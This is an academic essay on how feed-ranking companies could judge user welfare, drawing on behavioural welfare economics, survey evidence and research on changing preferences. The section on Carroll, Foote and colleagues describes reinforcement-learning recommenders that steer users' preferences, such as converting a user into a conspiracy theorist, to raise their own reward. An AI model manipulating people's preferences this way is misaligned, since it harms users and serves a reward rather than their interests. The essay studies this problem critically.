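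The economist Amartya Sen's account of freedom explains why. He distinguishes its opportunity aspect, which concerns what a person can achieve, from its process aspect, which concerns whether she decides for herself and whether others interfere. The two can conflict, as when someone wants to speak for herself at a meeting even though a colleague would put her case better. Sugden's criterion covers only opportunity, so it does not distinguish between the two apps.

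The process aspect also supports the view that choice deserves respect in its own right. Sunstein quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about what happens to our self-respect when others manipulate our choices, even if they are right about our interests. The same concern applies to choice engines. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. If we defend freedom of choice only because each person knows best what is good for her, an engine that could identify what is good for her better than she can would undermine that defence. If the way she comes to choose also matters, she can still object when an engine tricks her into a choice that is good for her.

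A feed company could turn this into three rules:

- **No deception.** If a notification tells Ana that someone mentioned her, someone did. If the app says a post appears because of her friends, that is why it appears.
- **A ranking she can understand.** She can find out in plain words what moves a post up and what each control will do. Publishing code does little for most users.
- **A ranking she can refuse.** She can switch to another order without losing her contacts, and the app doesn't switch her back.

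Respect for process is also a reason to use what psychologists call boosts, which teach people skills or give them tools for making decisions. The review of Rizzo and Whitman recommends boosts because they need the person's active cooperation and do not require anyone to know her true preferences. An app could teach Ana how skipping and muting change her feed, and let her decide how to use that knowledge.

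### Why a constraint is not an objective

These rules limit how the company may pursue its objective. They do not supply one. Let V(r) be whatever the company wants from a ranking r, and let D(r) be the number of times the company deceives a user in producing it. It could treat honesty as part of its objective or as a constraint:

Objective: maximise V(r) − λD(r)

Constraint: maximise V(r) among rankings with D(r) = 0

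The number λ is the penalty for each deception. If λ is 5 and a false notification adds 8 to V, a company that maximises the first expression will send it. Raising λ to 10 stops that notification but not one that adds 12. Under the constraint, the company never sends a false notification, however much it would add to V.

The difference remains even if the company cares only about reducing deception. Suppose one false notification would lure a user away from a thread in which strangers have posted five falsehoods. A company that minimises the number of falsehoods users see would send it, but one bound by a rule against deceiving users would have to find an honest way to draw the user away. Nozick called such rules side constraints.

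Constraints are practical because a company can satisfy several at once, whereas it usually cannot maximise two objectives at once. But they permit many different rankings. A feed that puts news first and one that puts comedy first can both be honest, intelligible and easy to refuse, and even an empty feed would satisfy a rule against deception. The company therefore needs another standard to choose among the permitted rankings.

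Understanding also comes in degrees, and it can conflict with opportunity. Sen notes that a person may have more control over a process and still be less able to bring about what she values. A ranking simple enough for Ana to fully understand may choose worse posts for her than a neural network that nobody can fully explain. Sen thinks the relative importance of process and opportunity varies with the choice and its context. For a feed, it may be enough that Ana understands the terms on which she hands over the ranking: what the company is trying to maximise, what it uses to do so and how she can take back the decision. Patients consent to surgery on much the same basis, without knowing how to perform it.

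## Which choices and survey answers should count

A company that has ruled out deception still has to choose between news and comedy for Ana. If it wants to learn the answer from her, it has to decide which of her choices or survey answers count as evidence of what is good for her. Sugden can avoid this decision, but Bernheim, the builders of two-system models and the defenders of surveys can't, and it is the first point on which their standards differ.

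### How pruning changes Ana's verdict

Under P*, one contrary choice blocks a ranking. Removing situations from the welfare-relevant domain can eliminate contrary choices but can't add any, so P* can rank more pairs in a smaller domain.

| Situations that count | What P* ranks | Optimal items |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight, lunch and Sunday | C above T | N and C |
| Lunch and Sunday | C above T, N above T | N and C |
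| Midnight and Sunday | C above T | N and C |
| Midnight and lunch | C above T, C above N | C |
| Sunday only | N above C, C above T, N above T | N |

If the company stops counting Ana's midnight choice out of concern about late-night scrolling, the quarrel thread loses to news as well as to comedy, but news and comedy remain tied because she still picks comedy at lunch. News wins only if the company drops lunch too, and it is hard to see what is wrong with a choice she makes wide awake in the middle of the day. If the company drops only Sunday, comedy wins.

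No pruning can make the quarrel thread best, because Ana ranks comedy above it in every situation. But whoever sets the boundary of the domain decides whether news or comedy is best.

Pruning can also go too far. If no remaining situation offers both news and comedy, Ana never picks either one over the other simply because she never faces that choice, and the company has no evidence about the pair. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that if the conditions that cause errors are far more common than those that don't, the rare choices may be the best guide. The company therefore can't just trust her most frequent choices and treat the rest as mistakes.

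### Evidence of misunderstanding

Bernheim presumes that a choice counts until somebody shows that it rests on a misunderstanding. He calls a choice a mistake if the person misread her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and she picks something else from the same options in a setting where she doesn't misread them. Economists often define a mistake instead as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, but that definition is circular because they infer those preferences from the choices they don't consider mistaken.

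Suppose a red box holds apples and a yellow box holds pears. Norma has looked inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, and takes it because she prefers bananas to apples. Her choice may not be a mistake, since she may also prefer pears to apples. If she looks again and takes the red box, her earlier choice was a mistake, and a planner acting for her should ignore it. The planner has no such ground for overruling her taste in fruit, because if he thinks she ought to prefer pears, he merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life.

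Researchers can look for misunderstandings without knowing what a person prefers. They can ask her factual questions, study how attention, memory, forecasting and learning work in the relevant setting, or test whether she grasps a concept that the decision requires. In one of Bernheim's examples, an investment of $10 grows by 6% a day for fifteen days, and another investment pays $24 after fifteen days. The two pay almost the same amount, so someone who offers different prices for them is reacting to the description. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers can discard his price for the first investment and keep his price for the second.

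Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and wishes she had apples, she may just have changed her mind, but she has identified an error if she explains that she thought the box held bananas.

Bernheim applies this standard strictly, even to a well-known study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. They found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and they treated the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistaken. Bernheim objects that their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The shoppers may not have been thinking about it at the shelf, but the study doesn't establish this. A tag that mentions tax might instead change how people feel about spending the money.

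### Choices made in advance

Many economists would exclude Ana's midnight choice for a different reason, namely that she makes it when the temptation is in front of her. Bernheim and Taubinsky give an example of the same conflict, in which Norma plans to eat salad for lunch but wants pizza when lunchtime comes. Salad is better for her if only her plans count, and pizza is better if only her lunchtime choices count. If both count, P* ranks neither above the other, although it might still rank salad plus fifty cents above pizza.

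Bernheim rejects the general rule that people's plans should take priority over their choices in the moment, because the plans may be what is distorted. He adds that many cultures value living in the moment, and that few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent more time at work. He suspects that some economists who favour plans are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

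Bernheim makes an exception for drug addiction. He and Rangel cite research on a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive substances make this system malfunction, so that it overestimates the coming reward when an addict encounters a cue associated with the drug. This is evidence of faulty forecasting, but only for addictive substances. Anyone who wants to exclude Ana's midnight choices as a kind of addiction needs comparable evidence about feeds.

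Letting Ana choose which of her choices should prevail would not show that her advance choices are better. Economists call this a metachoice, meaning a choice between decision problems. She has to make it before she faces either problem, so it is itself an advance choice, and relying on it "assumes the conclusion", as Bernheim and Taubinsky put it.

Her metachoices may also conflict with each other. To resolve that conflict, the company would need her to choose between them, but she would make that choice at a particular time and in a particular mood too, so the same problem could recur without end. Bernheim arranges choice problems in levels, where each problem is a choice among problems on lower levels. For cases where the act of choosing itself affects well-being, he considers the assumption that the features of the problem stop mattering at a high enough level, but he notes that no pattern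 of choices could test this assumption.

A metachoice can also introduce new errors. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma can take a test in history or biology and earns a dollar for each right answer. She would get 80 answers right in history and 85 in biology, so switching to biology is worth $5 to her. If she wrongly expects to get 70 right in history and 95 in biology, she will pay up to $25 to switch.

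### Clickbait, autoplay and late-night scrolling

Bernheim's test excludes most clicks on clickbait. Suppose Ana taps a headline that promises a shocking verdict and finds an article about a trial that hasn't started. The company can ask users what they expect before they tap, and show them the same article under an honest headline another time. If they expect a verdict and skip the article under the honest headline, the company has evidence of both a misunderstanding and a reversal.

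A user who clicks on a headline that falsely promises a verdict may have made good use of the little information she had. But she chose "whatever this headline refers to", so her click isn't evidence that she wanted the article. If she then sees that there is no verdict and reads on for five minutes, her choice to keep reading does count as evidence.

Videos watched on autoplay should count as evidence of what a user wants only if she noticed watching them. Suppose Ana watches five videos when each starts by itself, but stops after two when she has to press play. This conflict doesn't show which session was mistaken, because she may be glad not to have to press the button. The company could ask her how many videos she has watched since she sat down. If she says five and the log shows five, they all count. If she says two, she has lost track, and the videos she didn't notice are poor evidence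 of what she wants.

Late-night scrolling in general doesn't qualify for exclusion. Tiredness may change what Ana wants without making her misunderstand anything, and at midnight she still knows what a comedy clip is. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which the weather affects decisions that have no immediate consequences, and they know of no objective reason to call either the rainy-day choice or the sunny-day choice biased. The same seems true of choices made at different hours. To exclude her midnight choices, the company would need evidence of a specific error, such as Ana expecting to watch for ten minutes on nights when she stays for an hour.

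A similar error could disqualify her Sunday choice. If she expects to read the news attentively at midnight, but is always too tired by then to follow it, she has misjudged what she is choosing. Comedy is then best, because her Sunday choice no longer counts. The test doesn't automatically favour restraint, and a company that measured what its users understand might well reverse these verdicts.

### Learning from users who choose consistently

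For some decisions, no condition is clearly the trustworthy one. For example, neither a news default nor a comedy default is neutral. For such cases, Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, estimate the preferences of people who choose the same option under every frame, or way of presenting the options. They then consider what can be inferred from these people about everyone else. Cohen (2021), in the lecture slides *Section 6*, compares the frame to an instrumental variable, a source of outside variation that economists use to separate one influence from another.

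In the earlier example, 20% of users switched away from a news default and 30% from a comedy default, which implied that 60% of consistent choosers prefer news. This calculation requires the two groups of users to be alike, which a company can ensure by assigning defaults at random. It also assumes that the default affects what people choose but not how good each feed is for them, and that consistent choosers pick the feed they prefer.

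Finally, the 60% figure is exact only if no users always choose the opposite of their default. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on the share of consistent choosers who prefer news. If 10% of users always choose the opposite, the same data imply that 20% always want news and 10% always want comedy, so two thirds of consistent choosers prefer news.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the other half of the users could all prefer news or all prefer comedy, so the share of all users who prefer news could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Narrowing this range requires some way to relate people's preferences to their sensitivity to the default. The following breakdown is invented but fits the same totals.

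| Group | Share of all users | Consistent choosers in the group | Consistent choosers who prefer news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| New users | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Most consistent choosers are experienced, so 60% of consistent choosers overall prefer news. But if the inconsistent users in each group share the tastes of the consistent ones in that group, only 45% of all users prefer news, and a comedy default would suit more users than a news default. Goldin and Reck stress that recovering the preferences of a whole population depends on how consistency relates to preferences. They develop tools for studying this relationship and illustrate them with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans.

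Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a man who always mistakes apples for oranges. His choices satisfy the weak axiom, yet he keeps getting the wrong fruit. Inconsistent users may also have no settled preference to estimate. The method seems most useful for setting a default for new users, about whom the company knows little. It is less informative about Ana, whose choices conflict, and it is hard to apply to the hour of the day, because the company can't randomly assign people to open the app at midnight.

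### The case against self-reports, and for them

A company could rely less on behaviour and ask people how happy or satisfied they are, or whether their time on the app was well spent. Supporters of self-reported well-being argue that people generally know how they feel and are willing to say so. They also regard a person's report of an experience as more direct evidence of its quality than the earlier decision to have it.

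Bernheim doubts that survey answers about happiness or satisfaction can define welfare. One problem is that a question about happiness can leave out things that matter to the person answering. At a party, Norma says she would be happier with wine but takes a soda because she has to drive home. A broader question, such as one about life satisfaction, may cover what "happier" left out, but it doesn't specify how much weight her answer should give each part of her life. If her parents used to tell her she must feel "very satisfied" whenever she finished something difficult, the word "satisfied" may make her think mostly of achievements.

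The problem of weighting could decide what a feed recommends, because the company's choice of survey question could determine which content does best. Comedy will probably do well if the company asks Ana whether she enjoyed her session, but news may do better if it asks whether her time was well spent.

Survey scales are also a problem because a 4 out of 7 has no fixed meaning. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. They may have changed what they count as a normal score. Similarly, users of a feed that slowly gets worse might keep rating it 4 because an evening spent on it still seems typical to them.

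People may also have motives for answering inaccurately. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though many rated their past happiness that low. One group predicted how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another predicted how happy they would say they were after one. The second group gave higher numbers. Researchers can check reported incomes against tax records, but they have no comparable record of happiness.

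Despite these objections, Bernheim thinks self-reports are useful for predicting what people would choose if they understood the consequences. Nobody can choose how likely an oil spill is, but economists can estimate from reported well-being what a cleaner environment is worth to people. People who misjudge how a long commute will feel may choose the wrong home, and commuters' reports can help correct for this. A company that uses answers this way can combine the "enjoyed" and "well spent" questions with other data and test how well they predict informed choices between two versions of the feed, without having to decide which question is right.

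Self-reports may also capture effects on well-being that choices can't. Suppose Ana feels guilty whenever she skips a report about a war, so she opens every one she sees. She might be happier with a feed that showed fewer, but the choices she makes once a report is on her screen can't reveal this. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that self-reports may handle such cases more easily than choice-based methods.

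### What Twitter users wanted to see

In a Twitter audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues asked users a narrower question, whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in front of them. Each answer is a stated preference about particular content rather than a rating of the user's overall happiness, so the problems of scope and weighting are smaller. Users may still give answers that make them look good.

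Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They used a browser extension to collect the top of each participant's engagement-based feed while hiding it from the participant. Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets to the chronological ones, but they did not prefer the engagement-based political tweets. The two feeds also differed in tone and in their effect on readers.

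| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |

Readers felt happier with the engagement-based feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since platforms look for rankings that bring people back. The results are a real example of the weighting problem, because the data don't determine how much happiness makes up for the extra anger.

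The audit doesn't show that engagement with political tweets is mistaken in Bernheim's sense, because a user may know exactly how angry a political thread will make her and read it anyway. But the results give a company good reason to find out whether users anticipate that anger.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based feed.

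However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more from their own side, but this tie-break adds a goal that didn't come from the users' answers. The simulation was exploratory, and it could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement-based ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones by opponents that users would welcome.

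Platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so a company that wanted to rank this way would have to survey a small share of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only as far as it is consistent with, and predictive of, what users say they want. A simpler approach is to add the predicted answer to the existing score:

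Score = expected minutes + w × predicted answer

Suppose the model predicts that Ana would answer −0.5 for the quarrel thread, 0.5 for comedy and 0.8 for news, and expects her to spend 12, 9 and 4 minutes on them. The quarrel thread ranks first if w, the weight on the predicted answer, is below 3. Comedy ranks first if w is between 3 and about 16.7, and news if w is higher. The survey helps to demote the quarrel thread, but the choice between comedy and news depends on w, which the survey can't determine.

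The time of the survey matters too. Ana may say at midnight that she wants more comedy and on Sunday that she wants more news. If the company surveys people only while they are using the app, most of her answers will come from the same late hours as most of her clicks. As Bernheim notes, self-reports can be as inconsistent as choices, so a company that relies on self-reports still needs a rule for which ones count.

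### What it would take to exclude midnight

A company that wants to exclude Ana's midnight choices would have to show that she misunderstands something at midnight that she understands under the conditions in which it counts her choices, and that the misunderstanding changes what she picks. Suppose it asks her at midnight how long she stayed the night before, and on randomly chosen nights tells her the true figure. If she says fifteen minutes when the log shows fifty, and she chooses differently on the nights when she learns the truth, the company can discard her uninformed midnight choices.

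Ana's informed midnight choices remain in the domain, however. If she knows she will probably stay for fifty minutes and still picks comedy over news, the company has learned nothing that would justify showing her news instead. It would also need separate evidence against her choice at lunch.

The wording of the message also matters. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that if researchers point out an inconsistency and ask people to think again, people may resolve a genuine conflict just to satisfy the researchers. Bernheim suggests having an adviser explain the consequences of each option without recommending any. For Ana, this could mean telling her about the fifty minutes without adding that sleep is important.

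A change in behaviour in the expected direction doesn't prove that people now choose better. When Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi taught people about compound interest, the lesson improved their understanding and raised what they would pay for investments whose growth they might otherwise have underestimated. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because they responded to the lesson's motivational parts rather than its substance. A company that sends users a message about their time should therefore check whether those who misjudged it most also change most. If everyone goes to bed earlier, including people who had guessed their time correctly, the message has probably persuaded them to stop without correcting any mistake.

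## Whether the standards hold when the feed changes what users choose

What Ana watches tonight affects what the feed shows her tomorrow, which may affect what she comes to want. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, describe this as a feedback loop in which users' behaviour and the recommendations evolve together. A test for misunderstanding at midnight misses this loop because it treats Ana's choices as facts about her that the company merely observes. Welfare economics offers less help with the problem than one might expect. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics, which has largely ignored the problems it creates for explaining behaviour and recommending policies.

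### Choosing a path instead of a post

Under Bernheim's definition, ancillary conditions must be exogenous, meaning outside the user's control. But on a feed, the user's behaviour helps determine nearly every condition after the first screen. Suppose Ana watches a quarrel thread at 11:40 and the feed responds with three more. If she had skipped it, the feed would have shown her comedy. By watching, she in effect chose a night of quarrels over a night of comedy, although she saw only one thread. The screen of quarrels she faces at midnight isn't an ancillary condition, because she helped bring it about.

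The object of choice is therefore a whole path of use, and the ancillary condition has to cover where Ana started and the rule the feed uses to respond to her. But there are far too many paths to observe. If Ana either watches or skips each of 20 posts, one session has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. If she opens the app once a night, she follows at most 365 of them in a year. Other users' records help only a little, because their histories lead them to different posts. And if the feed drops posts she has already seen, she can't take the same path twice.

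With options this specific, P* ranks far too much if we apply it directly to the company's log. Suppose Ana faces a choice between a night of quarrels and a night of comedy only once, and takes the quarrels. The log then contains no contrary choice, so the quarrels count as unambiguously chosen over the comedy. The same is true of every path she takes, so P* would rank whatever she happened to do above the alternatives.

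Bernheim and Rangel's framework avoids this result by assuming that the domain includes every finite menu, even those nobody has observed. A theory of behaviour then has to predict what the user would choose from each. For a feed, the obvious theory is the company's predictive model, but that model was trained on choices the feed helped to produce.

The company could describe paths more coarsely, by the minutes Ana spent, the share of news and the hour she stopped, so that many nights count as the same path. But forty minutes of quarrels that she went looking for would then count the same as forty minutes that the feed led her into.

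A better method is to assign users at random to whole feeds for a month and then let them choose between the feeds. Ana didn't bring about her assignment, so it is exogenous. But her choice at the end of the month reflects how the feed has changed her. Bernheim distinguishes hunger when ordering a meal from hunger when eating it. In the same way, Ana's taste when she picks a feed is an ancillary condition, while her taste when she later watches it is part of what she gets. To choose well between two feeds, she would have to know how each will change her, and the company may not know that either.

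### Predictions that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses "performativity" to mean the way predictions about people influence the outcomes they predict, as self-fulfilling predictions do. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism of recommender research covers performativity, self-fulfilling prediction and feedback loops, among other themes. An invented numerical example shows why a model of Ana's preferences is vulnerable to performativity.

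Suppose the system wrongly predicts, from the behaviour of similar users, that Ana prefers comedy to news. Of every 100 posts it shows her, 90 are comedy clips and 10 are news items. She opens half of each kind, so the log records 45 comedy clicks and 5 news clicks. A company that counts clicks will conclude that the prediction was right. It can easily correct this mistake by dividing clicks by the number of posts shown, which gives 50% for both.

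Now suppose that two months of this feed change her. She has got to know the comedians and lost track of the news, and she opens 60% of the comedy she is shown and 30% of the news. Dividing the number of items she opens by the number shown no longer reveals a mistake, because the prediction has come true. The company can't tell from the prediction's accuracy whether she already had this preference or the feed created it.

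The company could test whether the feed is producing users' tastes by showing 90 news items and 10 comedy clips to a random group of users like Ana. If they end up opening 60% of the news and 30% of the comedy, the feed is producing the tastes that appear in their choices. But both this group and the users who kept the original feed now really have the tastes they show, and the experiment doesn't measure which group is better off.

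This is a more serious problem for preference purification than ordinary bias. Purification assumes that what a person acts on consists of a stable valuation plus a bias that depends on the context:

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f)

Here x is the option, f is the context, V is the person's true valuation and b is the bias. Subtracting b from U works only because V does not depend on f. If two months of comedy change how much Ana values comedy on reflection, then V depends on the context too, and subtracting b no longer recovers a single true valuation.

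Models of recommenders have the same weakness. A two-system model can account for a feed that strengthens Ana's impulses, as long as her reflective side stays the same. If that side changes too, higher ratings and more frequent return visits could mean either that the feed serves her considered tastes better or that it has replaced them with ones that are easier to serve.

### When the whole outlook shifts

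*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), by Lukas Beck, examines whether economists can still judge outcomes by people's preferences when a policy changes those preferences. Preferences are endogenous in this sense when they depend on the system they are used to evaluate.

Beck thinks defenders of purification have good answers for small interventions. One is to ask which preference fits best with the person's other attitudes. Simon, for example, is training for a marathon, but he always takes cake at the work cafeteria and deeply regrets it. His regret and his ambition to run well both fit a preference for fruit, so we can judge his welfare by that preference without assuming he has an inner rational agent. This works because moving the cake doesn't make Simon give up the marathon.

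Large interventions may change the other attitudes too. In 2007 Ljubljana presented a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents objected, but approval was high once the cars had gone. Residents may have learned that the closure was better than they had feared, in which case their later judgement is better informed and should count. Beck can't rule this out, but also considers the possibility that residents favour whichever arrangement is in place. Living in a car-free centre may also change how much they enjoy being outdoors and how much they care about a quick journey. If so, their other attitudes support allowing cars before the closure and banning them afterwards.

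Some economists suggest asking which preferences a person would like to have. Beck doubts that people usually have such higher-order preferences and thinks assuming they do comes close to bringing back the inner rational agent.

Beck's own solution is to treat a preference as a range. Suppose an energy-saving appliance has an equal chance of saving its buyer €1,500 and costing her €1,000. If she gives losses double weight, it is worth ½ × 1,500 − ½ × 2 × 1,000 = −€250 to her. If she weights gains and losses equally, it is worth +€250. A law that makes the appliance standard may move her from the first valuation to the second, because the gamble becomes her new status quo. Beck says that the law's effect on her welfare lies between −€250 and +€250, without deciding which valuation is correct. Other evidence, such as a randomised trial that measures well-being another way, can then narrow the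 range. But if the estimate from that evidence falls outside the range, she would not choose in line with it under any condition, and the government has reason not to impose the policy on her.

It isn't clear whether a feed is more like the cafeteria or the car-free centre. Swapping two posts is a small intervention, but a feed that someone uses for an hour a day over several years is probably a large one, because it can change what they know, whom they follow and what they consider worth knowing. If a year of comedy also makes Ana stop caring whether she is well informed, comedy will fit her other attitudes.

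Beck's range would still give the company some guidance, but the company can change the range. Suppose a redesign is worth between −$3 and −$1 a month to users today, which counts against it. If the company runs the redesign anyway until some users value it at +$1, the range includes zero, and other evidence may then decide in the redesign's favour. The range works as a safeguard only if somebody can exclude valuations that the company itself produced. Beck allows analysts to exclude circumstances when they have good reason to.

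### Rules for changing preferences

Computer scientists have compared possible rules for this situation more directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a system that acts on a person over a series of steps. At each step t the person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state comes with its own way of scoring what the system does. Call that score R. Three simple rules differ only in whose scores they add up:

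Initial: Σ R(step t, as judged in state θ₀)

Current: Σ R(step t, as judged in state θₜ)

Final: Σ R(step t, as judged in the last state)

The main example is Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He scores each showing at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once the content has changed him. If doing nothing counts as zero, three steps give these totals.

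| Rule | Show conspiracies every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 0 |
| Current | +100 | 0 |
| Final | +300 | 0 |

The current rule permits the system to convert Bob because the two later scores outweigh his first objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise rewards over many steps, implicitly follow this rule because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a user if she would then yield a higher average reward than she ever could unchanged.

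Suppose that steering Ana towards quarrels reduces her time on a feed by 3 minutes a night for ten nights, while she resists, and then increases it by 2 minutes a night. Steering her loses the feed 10 minutes over 20 nights but gains it 70 over 60, so a feed optimised for her total time over 60 nights would steer her even if nobody at the company intended it.

The final rule gives the system even more freedom, because earlier objections don't count at all. Converting Bob is optimal even if there is only one step. The rule has some appeal, since people often judge best in retrospect, but it doesn't distinguish a user who has learned something from one whom the system has worn down.

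The initial rule forbids converting Bob. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it requires the system to keep him one, and to pull him back if he ever loses interest. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same. The rule can even push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences urges him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. If a feed kept following the preferences Ana had when she signed up, it would resist changes that came from her growing up as well as those caused by manipulation.

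Carroll and colleagues consider five further rules.

| Rule | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | What suits the preferences the user would have developed without the system | It gives no credit for helping her improve on them, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained | What suits her at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
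| Myopic | What suits her at the next step | It serves clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
| Privileged | What suits one set of preferences that the designer selects | The designer has to justify the selection, and serving those preferences may still change them |
| Unambiguous improvement | What every state she could reach scores at least as highly as doing nothing | When the states disagree, doing nothing may be all that is left |

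The last rule closely resembles P*, since both require agreement among conflicting versions of a person. When the versions disagree, P* leaves the options unranked, whereas the rule on unambiguous improvement has the system fall back on doing nothing. That is workable for an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed has to show something, so its designer must choose a baseline, such as chronological order, and defend it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a "do nothing" action can be hard to define in practice.

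They also point out that the mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers could also describe someone who finds opera unbearable until she has sat through one and then loves it for life. Most people would be glad that a feed kept recommending opera to her. The scores are the same as in the conspiracy case, so judging the two cases differently requires a view about which kinds of change are legitimate.

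These toy examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on a real feed. They also assume the designer knows exactly how people's preferences will change. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because better data wouldn't solve the problem of choosing a rule.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argues that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing how to shift users' preferences, and that even short-sighted systems shift them. It proposes estimating these shifts from past interactions before releasing a system, and keeping the system within a "trust region" around behaviour the designers believe is safe. A company could then find out in advance that a new ranking makes users fonder of arguments, but it would still have to decide whether that shift is unwanted.

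### Schubert and Sugden on learning new preferences

Sugden's criterion seems to avoid these difficulties, because a feed that changes Ana's preferences can't change how the criterion ranks her opportunity sets. Christian Schubert thinks this leaves out something people care about. In the article that prompted Sugden's reply, Schubert (2015) argues that Sugden's ideal of the responsible person lacks psychological substance and isn't a convincing role model.

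Schubert proposes a criterion of "opportunity to learn". As Sugden quotes him, we should ask whether institutions allow people "to try out and learn new preferences", instead of whether they let people satisfy the preferences they happen to have. On this view, a person who thinks of herself as continuing over time would want all her later selves to be able to keep discovering new tastes, and she might even accept limits on some of her choices to keep that possible. Two menus of the same size may differ greatly by this criterion if one is full of things she already likes and the other would introduce her to something new.

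Sugden answers that his responsible person is free to cultivate new tastes. He also doubts that people who want constraints want them in order to learn. Someone trying to quit alcohol or nicotine is more likely to be thinking about liver or lung disease. He thinks Schubert's view is closer to perfectionism than to a contract that citizens would accept. Perfectionism holds that some ways of living are better whether or not people want them.

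Sugden's main argument is an example in which you choose between two shops for your weekly shopping. One is a well-stocked supermarket that sells everything you normally buy, along with a wide if unexciting range of other things to try. The other sells a few esoteric products, none of which you have ever consumed. You would learn more at the second shop, but hardly anyone would choose it for their weekly shopping. Sugden concludes that learning new preferences is a second-order concern, which could at most supplement opportunity. He adds that a market that satisfies his criterion lets people try anything if they will pay what it costs to supply, and that esoteric shops will survive if enough people want them.

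This example shows that opportunity to learn can't replace opportunity. Nobody wants a feed made up entirely of unfamiliar subjects. But Schubert needs only the weaker claim that learning matters too, which the example doesn't refute. Sugden's supermarket already offers plenty to learn from, because customers walk past unfamiliar products every week.

If a feed stops showing Ana kinds of music she hasn't played before, her opportunity set looks the same, because she can still search for anything by name. But she can't search for a kind of music she doesn't know exists, so it hardly counts as one of her options, much like a chronological tab hidden five menus deep.

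If we leave such things out of her opportunity set, Sugden's criterion can sometimes rank a narrowing feed as worse. Suppose a broad feed would leave Ana able to find posts on ten subjects, while a narrow one would leave her aware of only four of them. The smaller set lies inside the larger one, so the broad feed is better. But if the narrow feed also introduces her to one subject that the broad feed would not, the criterion no longer ranks the two, so a company could escape criticism by adding a single new subject.

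Sugden's appeal to specialist shops is also weaker for feeds. These shops survive because some people already want what they sell. A feed that never shows anyone esoteric posts may prevent demand for them from arising, which leaves the people who make them little reason to continue. His reply is more convincing when a company offers a separate ranker for discovery and tells users about it. Ana can then decide how much she wants to learn, without anyone imposing Schubert's answer on her.

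### A feed that wins its users over

The standards can fail in opposite ways when a feed changes people thoroughly. Suppose a company randomly assigns similar users to a news feed, a comedy feed or a quarrel feed for six months, then describes all three feeds honestly and asks the users to rank them. We can treat each group's ranking as the one Ana would give after living with that group's feed.

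| After six months of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | News | Comedy | Quarrels |
| Comedy feed | Comedy | News | Quarrels |
| Quarrel feed | Comedy | News | Quarrels |

Even the people whose feeds showed them quarrels would rather have something else. If they choose the same way from every pair of feeds, they unambiguously choose both news and comedy over quarrels, and the conflict between news and comedy remains. P* is still useful here, although the company partly shaped these choices.

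If the company improves the quarrel feed until its users put it first, P* can no longer rank anything above it. The company has then removed the objection by changing people more completely, and Bernheim's test for mistakes gives no reason to discard their choices if they understand what they are choosing. Asking users whether they are better off has the same weakness, as it did with the month-long defaults.

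The rule on unambiguous improvement is less vulnerable to this strategy, because users who still dislike quarrels can block the quarrel feed. But those who have come to love quarrels may block news and comedy, leaving only the baseline. Model-based welfare depends on whether any of the users' goals stayed the same. If all three groups still want to be asleep by midnight, the company can judge the feeds by that goal. It should therefore record what users care about before and after the six months, and look for goals that no feed has changed.

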